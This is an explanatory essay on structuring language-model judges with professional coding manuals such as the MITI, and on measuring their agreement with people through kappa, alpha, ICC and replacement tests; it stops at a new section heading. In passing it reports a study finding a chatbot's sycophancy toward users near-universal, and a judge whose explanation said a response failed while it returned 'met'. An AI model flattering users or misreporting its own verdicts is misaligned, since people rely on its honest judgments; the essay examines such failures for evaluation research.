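# Using Professional Coding Manuals to Structure the Judgments of AI Models

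## Coding manuals, rubrics and model judges

A coding manual is a published scheme of categories, definitions and decision rules that a profession uses to turn observed behaviour into data. Psychotherapy researchers have manuals for recording what a therapist does in a session, psychiatrists have manuals for diagnosis, and political scientists have schemes for sorting news reports into protests, riots and assassinations. The person who applies the scheme is called a coder, and each category is called a code. Other people can use the resulting counts and ratings to compare sessions, countries or years.

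Researchers and companies now give much of this work to language models. A model judge is a language model that labels or scores text, such as a therapy transcript, a news story or another model's output. It doesn't need a coding scheme, and if someone asks whether a counsellor did well, it will return a fluent paragraph and a mark out of ten. It will also work from a professional manual if someone pastes one into its instructions.

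Whether a manual helps depends on its effect on reliability and oversight. Reliability means that the judge gives the same codes to the same material from run to run, and that those codes match the ones other models and trained people give. Oversight means that a person who did not do the coding can check it and correct any mistakes. A consistent judge may still need correcting, since a model can repeat the same wrong code a thousand times. Using a manual may also have a drawback, because a profession's categories carry its assumptions, some of which are disputed.

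### What a manual contains

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method from the 1980s for helping people change a behaviour such as drinking or smoking. The counsellor avoids arguing and tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, largely by asking questions and reflecting back what the client says. To check whether a counsellor is doing this, researchers mostly use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), the most widely used standard in research and training according to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on MI in veterinary practice. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) sets out the latest version in about forty pages.

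The coding rules first define what is to be coded. A coder listens to a random twenty-minute segment of a session, knowing beforehand which change the session aims at. An uninterrupted stretch of counsellor speech is called a volley, and each complete thought within it is called an utterance. The coder gives each utterance at most one code and uses each code at most once per volley. A coder who is unsure whether to split a stretch of speech leaves it whole.

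The MITI has ten codes for behaviour: Giving Information, Persuade, Persuade with Permission, Question, Simple Reflection, Complex Reflection, Affirm, Seeking Collaboration, Emphasizing Autonomy and Confront. Greetings, remarks about the schedule and half-finished thoughts are not coded. The definitions are often narrower than the everyday meanings of the words. An Affirm, for example, must name something specific and positive about the client, such as a strength or an effort. Praise for the ideas a client has just come up with counts, but "You did great!" is too general.

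Much of the manual deals with the borders between codes. Moyers and colleagues give worked examples on both sides of a border and then a default for cases of doubt:

- Between Persuade and Giving Information, the coder chooses Giving Information.
- Between a simple and a complex reflection, the coder chooses simple.
- Between Confront and a reflection, the coder assigns no code.
- Between a code for good MI practice (Affirm, Seeking Collaboration, Emphasizing Autonomy) and some other code, the coder chooses the other code.

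Every coder meets borderline cases, and these defaults make coders err in the same direction, which raises agreement whether or not the code is right. Moyers and colleagues chose that direction deliberately, to keep coders from too readily assigning the codes that matter most to the theory.

Alongside the counts, the coder gives the whole segment four global scores from 1 to 5. Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk concern how the counsellor handles the client's arguments for and against changing. The other two are Partnership and Empathy. The coder starts at 3 and moves up or down, guided by a description and examples for each point. Empathy is a high-inference code because the coder has to guess what the counsellor understood, whereas a Question is low-inference because the coder can mostly identify it from the words. The MITI therefore includes overall impressions, but ties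 each to a named dimension and a scale with described points.

The MITI is derived from a longer instrument, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC). Version 2.1 of the *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) sets out fifteen main categories of counsellor behaviour and a separate set for what the client says. Coders assign a code to every counsellor utterance, and a full coding takes three passes through the recording. The MITI takes one pass and covers only the counsellor, so it leaves out client change talk, as *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* acknowledges. That manual comes from CASAA, the University of New Mexico centre behind both instruments. Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2010) defend the MITI's simplicity in *Revised Global Scales*, the manual for an earlier version, arguing that the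 more complicated elements of clinical practice are very hard to capture reliably. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5* (Houck, Moyers and colleagues) merged the MISC with a sister system and changed its rating scales, so anyone who reports "MISC codes" has to name the version.

### Training the coders

Coders need training as well as a manual. Miller and colleagues found that people typically need 40 hours of it before they agree well enough with one another. Trainees first learn to split speech into utterances and to tell open questions from closed ones, then add reflections, and only then attempt global ratings. Trainers test them on transcripts that have "gold standard" codes. Group sessions, probably weekly, continue afterwards to prevent drift, a gradual change in how a coder applies the codes. Clinical experience did not predict who would learn easily. For practice, CASAA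 publishes sessions in coded and uncoded form, including role-plays of poor MI, because real examples are not widely available.

Some projects follow this more closely than others. For *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) needed human coders to score therapist replies written by models. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learnt the MITI from the manual and twenty example transcripts, then coded ten transcripts in each of three practice rounds and discussed their disagreements.

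Violante, McLeod and Hogue (2025), in *Using a Single Measure To Assess Adherence and Differentiation in Family Therapy*, set a formal standard for coders using a different therapy scheme. Their two coders read the manual, scored five sessions together and ten separately with discussion, and then scored thirty more independently. Before either could code alone, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, had to exceed 0.59 on every item. If an item later fell below 0.60, both received more training on it.

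### One turn, coded by hand

Suppose a counsellor tells a client who wants to drink less: "You've cut down before, so you know you can. What would help this time?"

Under MISC 2.1, this is one volley with two utterances. The first expresses confidence in the client based on something she has already done, so it is an Affirm. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, "You've succeeded through some difficult changes in the past", said to a client who doubts she can do it. The second utterance allows a wide range of answers, so it is an Open Question. The first code would change if the client had just said that she had cut down before and knew she could do it again. The counsellor would then only be repeating what she had said, and the right code would be Reflect, however encouraging it sounded.

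MITI 4.2.1 produces a slightly different record because it has a single Question code for open and closed questions. The second utterance, "What would help this time?", might also count as Seeking Collaboration. Moyers and colleagues give that code to "What would be helpful for you?" when a counsellor is asking how the client wants to use the session. The sample question is about the drinking, so the case is weaker, and a coder in doubt chooses Question. The first utterance is also hard to code because it falls between two of the manual's examples, an Affirm that ends "I am confident that you will be successful again when you are ready" and a Reflection that reads "You feel confident you can quit drinking because you have done it before". Affirm seems the better code if the client has been voicing doubt, but an unsure coder would choose Reflection.

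| Judgment | "You've cut down before, so you know you can." | "What would help this time?" |
|---|---|---|
| MISC 2.1 (2008) | Affirm | Open Question |
| MITI 3.1.1 (2010) | MI Adherent (one code for affirming, supporting, asking permission and stressing choice) | Open Question |
| MITI 4.2.1 (2014) | Affirm; Reflection if in doubt | Question; Seeking Collaboration only if clear |
| Free-form verdict | "warm and helpful, 8 out of 10", for the whole turn | |

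The verdict in the last row may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell why the counsellor lost two points, whether the warmth lay in the encouragement or in the question, or what a 7 would have looked like. MITI coders do not rate warmth, and Moyers and colleagues warn against confusing it with Empathy. The coded record, "Affirm, Question", shows what the counsellor did but not whether it was the right thing to do with this client at this moment.

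### Putting the manual into a prompt

A model judge gets its instructions as a prompt, the text that a user or developer sends with the material to be judged. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) propose a layout that both people and models can read. Each category has a label, a one-sentence definition, a clarification of what else belongs, a negative clarification of what does not, and examples of both with reasons. The prompt opens with a general instruction and closes with a reminder of the permitted answers. In their version of a scheme for political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, but a crowd that attacks the police belongs under "violent political demonstration".

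Spelling this out matters because a model already has associations with words like "riot" or "protest" from its training data, and projects define such words differently. Halterman and Keith note that one American dataset counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, while another well-known scheme excludes them. The two researchers also put the whole codebook into the prompt at once. A model given only the definition of assassination might apply it to a drone strike, because the prompt would not show that drone assassinations have their own code.

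Cardozo, Brown and colleagues used a similar approach for motivational interviewing (MI) in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*. Their prompt defined each technique and included instructions for telling similar categories apart (open and closed questions, simple and complex reflections) and for handling greetings and ambiguous remarks. The model had to return its decisions with a short explanation.

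Giving a model the manual's text does not give it the 40 hours of training. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (2024) points out that human coders also learn a scheme through discussion and spoken instructions, and *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) adds that decisions made this informally often never reach the written codebook. Whoever writes the prompt has to find those decisions and put them into words. A judge that works from text alone also departs from the instrument's instructions. Miller and colleagues insist that coders never work from a transcript alone, because tone and pace carry information, and under the MITI the difference between a Confront and a reflection often depends on voice.

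### From free judgment to decision tree

A developer can give a model judge more or less structure. For the counsellor's turn above, the range would look roughly like this:

- In a free-form judgment the model answers "How good is this reply?" and picks its own criteria, which may change with the next reply.
- A rubric is a list of criteria written for one particular evaluation: "Does the reply recognise a strength? Does it invite the client to talk? Score each from 1 to 5." *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends concrete examples for every point on such a scale. It also asks researchers to decide in advance whether the model scores texts singly or compares them, and whether it must quote the passage behind each score.
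- With an imported manual, the model gets the profession's categories, border rules and defaults, and applies them all in one go.
- In a decision tree, the model answers small questions in a fixed order and the answers determine the code. A tree built from the MITI might begin by asking whether the utterance asks the client something. If so, does it clearly share power with the client? Yes leads to Seeking Collaboration and anything else to Question.

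Each step down this list moves choices from the model to whoever wrote the scheme.

### Content, format and provenance

The approaches on the list don't fall on a single scale from loose to strict, because structure can constrain a judgment in separate ways. It can constrain the content by fixing which considerations count and what each category means. It can also constrain the format by requiring a particular kind of answer, such as a number, one label from a list, or a record with set fields. Schemes also differ in provenance, which covers whose they are and what authority they carry.

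Asking a judge for a score from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason fixes the format of its response but barely constrains the content, so "8" and "warm and helpful" would be a valid response. A judge that works through the MITI definitions in a page of loose prose is constrained in content but hardly at all in format. Cardozo and colleagues constrained both, and used software to check that every response had the required fields. They describe the check as an aid to reproducibility and auditing that was not intended to alter the codes. Such a check can catch a missing field or an invalid label, but not a valid label in the wrong place.

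A
 codebook does not need a profession behind it to be detailed, either. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a language model is prompted to draft the codebook, with a definition, inclusions, exclusions and an example for every code. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), the research team wrote codebooks for student responses, with notes to separate each code from those most easily confused with it. The team revised the codebooks over two pilot rounds, guided by where the model coders disagreed. These codebooks read much like the MITI, but they lack its years of use by people who did not help write it.

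Developers probably often ask a model to "score this session with the MITI" without supplying the manual. The answer will use MITI labels, but their definitions will come from the model's training, quite possibly from several versions of the manual at once.

Adapted manuals fall in between. Cardozo and colleagues drew on both the MISC and the MITI, but left out the global scores and had no codes for seeking collaboration or emphasising autonomy. These changes may suit their purpose, and they are open about them. But Moyers and colleagues caution in the 2010 manual that an altered MITI may not give the same reliable information as the published one, so a prompt "based on the MITI" needs its own evidence of reliability.

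Even the unaltered instrument has less evidence behind it in some places than its reputation suggests. For "good" practice, Moyers and colleagues suggest two reflections for every question, with at least half of all reflections being complex. They say these thresholds are based on expert opinion and lack validity data. A model judge that reports "good MI competence" relies on these thresholds as well as the instrument's definitions.

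## Measuring agreement between coders, and what agreement leaves open

Coders who share a manual still disagree, so Violante and colleagues retrained their coders whenever agreement on an item fell too low. Anyone who wants a model judge to do a coder's work first needs to measure this disagreement. There are several measures, and the same set of codes can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

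### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders give the same code. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it the same way for a model and a person. The measure is easy to understand, but *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistics for clinical tests, warns that it may mislead. Two coders who assigned codes at random would also match some of the time.

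Cohen's kappa corrects for those chance matches. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of model judges with human ones, gives the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For each code, the share of items to which one coder gave it is multiplied by the share to which the other coder gave it, and Pe is the sum of these products. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and below-chance agreement gives a negative value.

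Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot is sycophantic, that is, how often it flatters users or gives way to them when it shouldn't. A trained coder reads 1,000 responses and finds sycophancy in 50 of them, a base rate of 5%. A second coder marks all 1,000 "absent" without reading any. The two agree on 950 responses, or 95%. But Pe is also 0.95 (0.05 × 0 for "present" plus 0.95 × 1 for "absent"), so kappa is 0.

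A careful coder does read the responses and marks 50 as sycophantic. Of these, 35 are among the 50 that the trained coder marked and 15 are not, so the careful coder also misses 15. The two coders agree on 970 of the 1,000 responses, or 97%. Chance agreement (Pe) is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is 0.065 / 0.095, or about 0.68. If half of the responses had been sycophantic and the careful coder had still made 30 errors, agreement would still be 97%, but Pe would be 0.5 and kappa 0.94.

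| Coder compared with the trained coder | True cases in 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy coder, always "absent" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Careful coder, rare code | 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 97% | 0.68 |
| Careful coder, common code | 500 | 485 | 15 | 15 | 97% | 0.94 |

When a code is very rare or very common, coders can have high percent agreement but a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe the result as highly contradictory, but in this example the lower kappa seems appropriate. With the rare code, the careful coder missed 30% of the true cases, and 30% of the responses marked sycophantic were not sycophantic. With the common code, both figures are 3%. That difference would matter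 a great deal to a developer who planned to review the flagged responses or retrain on them, but the two 97% agreement figures don't show it.

### A sycophancy code on nineteen transcripts

In a small sample, kappa can depend on a single item. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recorded 452 spoken conversations between people and GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They wrote a codebook for the AI's side of the conversation and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply it. The codes covered sycophancy and rhetorical techniques such as hedging and "Validation" (enthusiastic praise of the user's insight). They refined the instructions on 38 transcripts, then compared Gemini's codes with a researcher's on 19 others.

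On sycophancy, the model and the researcher agreed about 18 of the 19 transcripts (94.7%), with a kappa of 0.64. They also agreed about 18 of 19 on Validation, but kappa was 0. The researcher marked each code present in 18 transcripts, so the kappas differ only because of which transcript the two disagreed about. The researcher found no sycophancy in one transcript, and the model agreed about that transcript but also found none in one other. For Validation, the model marked the code present in all 19, like the lazy coder above. A second researcher coded the same transcripts and found sycophancy in every one. The model agreed with the second researcher about 89.5% of the transcripts, with a kappa of 0.

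Frantzi and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the skewed base rates, and also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.90 for sycophancy. With two possible codes, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the base rate, so it equals twice the percent agreement minus 1 and adds no information to the percentage. The lazy coder who marked 1,000 responses "absent" would also get a PABAK of 0.90. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that Geijer and colleagues describe as less sensitive to prevalence, would give that coder about 0.95.

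One or two conversations without sycophancy are too few to show whether the model can recognise such a conversation, whichever statistic is used, yet one of the study's findings is that "sycophancy was near-universal". The remedy is to find more conversations without sycophancy and to report the hits, misses and false alarms. Frantzi and colleagues do report their error counts, so readers can work out what happened.

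The same thing happens with rare codes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares model judges on the safety of AI responses. In one harm category, the judges' percentage overlap was often high while their chance-corrected agreement was near or below zero. The paper recommends reporting both figures.

### More coders, missing codes and rating scales

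Cohen's kappa is for two coders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, copes with gaps where a coder skipped an item, and suits both unordered codes and rating scales. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the codes were shuffled at random among the items. On a rating scale, the researcher can count a gap between 2 and 5 as a larger disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5. Alpha estimates chance from everyone's pooled codes, whereas kappa uses each coder's own rates, but the results are often close. In the example above, the careful coder with the rare code gets an alpha of 0.68 and the lazy coder gets −0.03. According to Geijer and colleagues, one drawback of alpha is that it does not separate one coder's systematic bias from random error.

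The intraclass correlation (ICC) is more common for ratings such as the MITI's global scores. It gives the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from noise or differences between coders. If all the sessions in a sample are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the coders' scores are close, because real differences between the sessions contribute little variance.

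There are several versions of the ICC. Geijer and colleagues say the choice depends on whether the same coders rate everything, whether they stand for a wider population of coders, whether the study will use one coder's score or the average of several, and whether coders must give the same score or only rank the items alike. The last question can change the result considerably. If one coder gives four sessions 2, 3, 4 and 5 for Empathy and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ICC for consistency is a perfect 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. A model that always scored sessions one point too high would likewise get a perfect ICC for consistency. It could be used to rank counsellors, but not to decide who meets a fixed standard. Geijer and colleagues say that an ICC is impossible to understand unless the report states which version it is.

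### Where the pass marks come from

Researchers usually describe kappa values in words, most often using the bands that Landis and Koch proposed. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement about upper-arm fractures, lists them: a negative kappa is "poor", one up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The study calls these categories arbitrary, though well recognised in its field.

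Other fields use different cutoffs. *A Test of Reliability*, on a hands-on method of diagnosis, calls 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate" and 0.40 to 0.59 "weak". *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* cites a proposal to accept clinical tests with a kappa above 0.40, whereas *RECOM* (2026), which uses model judges to score answers to Reddit questions, applies a threshold of 0.80 for alpha. The careful coder's 0.68 could therefore be called substantial or moderate, and it would easily pass the 0.40 threshold but, if it were an alpha, fail the 0.80 one.

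A band also ignores the margin of error. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* follows the statistician Kilem Gwet and chooses the label that the data support with 95% confidence, which may be lower than the label for the raw coefficient. Even with 1,000 responses, the careful coder's kappa has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80, which overlaps two Landis and Koch bands. With a few dozen transcripts, the interval would be much wider.

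Because kappa depends on the base rate, a coder will get different kappas on different material even if their skill stays the same. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, and that no value guarantees usefulness in practice. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to estimate how common a behaviour is across thousands of sessions, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but far too low to decide whether one counsellor passes a course.

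Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, show how a cutoff for reliability can affect the way a result is read. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 code 204 segments of physics students' discussions for four "ways of thinking", and compared the codes with those two people had agreed on. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and they treated values above 0.6 as reliable. Kappa for one theme rose from 0.45 to 0.60, right at the cutoff, after they improved the prompt and searched for the best randomness settings. But they chose those settings by looking at kappa on the same segments, so some of the gain may be due to chance, and they acknowledge the risk of overfitting. The two people coded to consensus, so the paper gives no human-to-human kappa to compare with the model's.

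The level of agreement trained people reach on the same material is a better standard than a single band of kappa values for every task. *Judge's Verdict* counted a model as human-like if its average kappa fell within one standard deviation of the human judges' average of 0.801. The models that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. This standard adjusts to the difficulty of the task, but it can be too easy to meet where people agree poorly.

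### Agreement with itself, with other models and with people

"The judge is reliable" may refer to three different comparisons, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

A model's agreement with itself is the easiest kind to measure, by running the same prompt several times and counting the changes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this with five AI judges on news summaries, scoring each item three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, run at temperature 0 (the setting that removes most of the randomness), gave different scores in about 2% of the pairs of runs. GPT-6 Luna did so in 25%.

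Coding the same material twice is a harder test of consistency for human coders than for a model. In *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study*, two people extracted data from 154 patient records a second time, on average 7.6 months after the first, so their reading of the instructions had time to change. A model given an identical prompt at temperature 0 has hardly any opportunity to vary, so its consistency is weak evidence that the codebook is clear or the codes are right.

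Agreement between different models is a stronger test, and it still needs no human coders. *RECOM* reports alphas of 0.90 for the relevance of answers and 0.85 for their faithfulness, from three judges scoring 10,000 items. But kappa and similar statistics assume that coders decide independently, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways. Their agreement may therefore come from correct judgments or from shared mistakes.

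*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reporting three kinds of agreement side by side. Five models and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
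|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the top two rows, models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but a model's agreement with a person was only 58% to 66% of the human level. Someone who saw only the model-to-model column would have concluded that the model judges were as good as human raters. Model agreement with people was much higher for task quality, at 88% of the human level, and task quality concerned constraints that a rater could verify. This fits the distinction between low-inference and high-inference codes, although Mukherjee and colleagues studied rubrics, not professional manuals. They also found that averaging several model judges moves the result toward what the judges have in common, not toward the human ratings.

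A model's measured agreement with people also depends on whether its ratings are compared with individual ratings or with their average. Mukherjee and colleagues found that correlating each model with the average of the three people raised the figure for task quality from 0.42 to 0.52, above the human-to-human figure of 0.47. The figure rose because an average is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to match, not because the models had improved. The human raters had been compared only with other individuals. A claim that a model "agrees with experts better than experts agree with each other" may rest on this mismatch.

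### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer. They point out that no established rule says whether, for instance, an accuracy score of 0.6 is sufficient to replace people. Individual people don't match the majority every time either. Their test, which they call the alt-test, therefore checks whether the model represents a group of coders as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three human coders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

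1. Leave out one human coder. For each item, work out what share of the remaining coders the model matches, and what share the left-out coder matches.
2. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out coder, and the items on which that coder does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the coder's proportion minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that the model is cheaper.
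4. Repeat this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two coders label a counsellor's remark Affirm, a third labels it Reflection, and the model labels it Affirm. When the third coder is left out, the model matches both remaining coders and the third coder matches neither, so the model wins the item. When either of the other two is left out, that coder and the model each match one of the remaining coders, so the item is a tie.

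Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But results varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A pass therefore applies to a particular code, so a developer who wants a model to apply the whole MITI would need to test each code separately. Testing rare codes requires many labelled utterances, since 100 utterances would contain only about five examples of a code with a 5% base rate.

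Calderon and colleagues set the margin, ε, at 0.1 when the humans are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.2 for experts, because expert time costs more. The test is therefore most lenient when the model is compared with experts, whose judgment is the most valuable. That may be a sensible trade for a research project, but a clinic might want a smaller margin.

The alt-test also requires the same people to code all the items, which large projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human codes for each item, compute Krippendorff's alpha, replace one of the three with the model's code, and compute alpha again. They repeat this over many random resamples. The model passes if they can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%. They ran 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71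 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. All the models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human coders had an alpha of 0.90 and substituting a model's codes lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

The allowance in Omar and colleagues' test grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. This is much lower than the 0.80 in *RECOM*, but the two thresholds serve different purposes. An alpha of 0.2 means there is some shared judgment for a model to preserve, not that the resulting codes are good enough to rely on.

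Both tests use human opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, a judge does best on their test by reproducing the majority vote on every item. A model would score lower for correctly spotting something most of the coders had missed. Omar and colleagues likewise note that any test based on human codes is limited by biases that humans and models share. They could check their own test on one set of images that came with independent correct labels, but nobody has such labels for empathy. On those images, 8 of the 9 model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

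### Reliability and validity

Agreement between coders concerns reliability. Validity is whether the codes measure what they are supposed to measure, and Geijer and colleagues note that establishing it requires an external criterion. A judge that scored empathy by counting the words in each reply would agree perfectly with itself and with any other judge that counted words, but its scores would be a poor measure of empathy. The same problem arises in professional use of the Rorschach inkblot test, where scorers can agree closely on how to code answers while psychologists argue about what the codes measure.

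Low reliability limits validity, because a code that changes from run to run can't reflect much of what happened in the session. But some agreement may come from conventions, such as the MITI's defaults for doubtful cases, so high reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

Agreement with trained people is usually the nearest thing to an external criterion, and it is better evidence than agreement among models. But it still compares judgments only with other judgments, and trained people can be unreliable too. In the field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, psychiatrists often disagreed about common diagnoses. Some codes can be checked against outside facts. If the clients of counsellors who received more MI-consistent codes drank less a year later, that would support the scheme in a way that kappa can't, because kappa measures only agreement between coders.

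Han and Kim found a small example of agreement without validity while checking their judges. One of their criteria passes a medical chatbot's response only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. They gave the judges a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, and two of them, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both wrongly passed it. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response failed, but then returned the value for "met".

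### Raising agreement without asking people

Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether a developer could improve a rubric without paying for any human coding. If several judges disagree about a clause, the clause may be ambiguous. The developer could then find the ambiguous clauses from the judges' outputs alone and have a model rewrite them.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into separate clauses, 75 in all. Five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) applied every clause to a set of practice items and gave reasons. For each quality being scored, Han and Kim picked the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to five and never more than half. The editor rewrote each of these clauses once. It received the disputed items, the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or failed,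 but never any human ratings.

They tried this on three datasets that already had human labels:

- SummEval has news summaries that experts rated on four qualities, such as coherence and fluency.
- HealthBench has medical conversations with physicians' verdicts on whether a response met a criterion.
- USR Topical-Chat has chatbot dialogue that people rated on six qualities.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the editor rewrote an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. The original rubric and three other versions brought the total to six conditions, and the judges received 129,770 requests. Before the evaluation, Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests and decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

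| Dataset | Change in alpha among judges (95% interval) | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The agreement measure in the last column is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and an accuracy score, macro F1, for HealthBench.

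On SummEval the method made the judges agree more, as intended. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 and ended 0.074 higher than in the random-clause control, so the gain came from the choice of clauses rather than the extra text. The judges came no closer to the experts, however. The interval allows an improvement of at most about 0.02, which is small next to the starting correlation of 0.50. Neither of the other datasets met the criteria for an effect. Agreement with humans fell on HealthBench, which suggests harm, but the fall was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons.

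The comparison with the control gives more reason to doubt the shortcut. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the random ones. None of these differences was statistically clear (on SummEval the interval ran from −0.043 to just above zero), so this is only a hint. Greater consensus didn't make each judge more consistent either. On SummEval, the two larger Claude models changed their scores between runs more often with the clarified rubric than with the original.

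Han and Kim's explanation is that a procedure without human labels cannot determine which reading of an ambiguous clause the human raters had in mind. The editor picks one reading, which may be wrong, and all the judges adopt it. This seems right, and it is a reason to use professional manuals like the MITI, whose border rules already settle many such readings. A judge with the full manual has less to guess. A developer who asks a model to "clarify" the MITI could lose that advantage even as alpha rises.

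The null results are weaker evidence than the SummEval result. On HealthBench the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items, so any effect would have been diluted. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have helped those judges interpret the edits the same way. Han and Kim also tried only one round of editing, with one editor.

### Refining a codebook with human ratings

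Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, also had models rewrite codebooks, but used human ratings to decide what went in. They began with datasets in which people had scored texts such as stories, essays and translations without recording their reasons. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, rated each text sixteen times. Zhang and colleagues kept the first attempt whose score matched the human one, assuming that reasoning that reaches the human score is more likely to resemble the human's. Another model then condensed this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each point on the scale. For story complexity, "The story is somewhat simple with few elaborate elements" became a description of elements that are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected".

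Four other models then rated fresh texts on eight tasks, using the old and refined codebooks. With the better of two sets of refined codebooks, the rank correlation with human ratings rose on average from 0.316 to 0.361, and agreement among the four models rose from an ICC of 0.580 to 0.621. The gains are modest, and only three of the eight improvements in correlation with human ratings were statistically significant.

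For ratings of how engaging a story is, however, the refined codebook lowered the four models' ICC from 0.883, by far the highest of any task, to 0.810. Their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the original agreement was superficial and came from a bias the models shared. If so, a developer who chose codebooks by agreement among models would have discarded the better one.

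Human ratings could plausibly explain the difference between the two studies, but the studies also used different models and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues rewrote whole codebooks while Han and Kim edited selected clauses. On SummEval, the one dataset both studies used, Zhang and colleagues' improvements in correlation with people were small and not significant. Their human standard was also cleaner than most because, in the datasets that listed each person's score, they discarded the texts on which ratings differed widely (a standard deviation above 1 point) and used the median rating for the rest. The discarded texts are the hard cases, which someone coding a therapist's sessions can't skip.

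## Free-form judgment compared with a manual

People expect a manual to improve a model's judgments largely because of research on human judgment. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts who weigh the evidence in their heads with procedures that combine it by a fixed rule, and the experts have seldom done better.

### Experts against formulas

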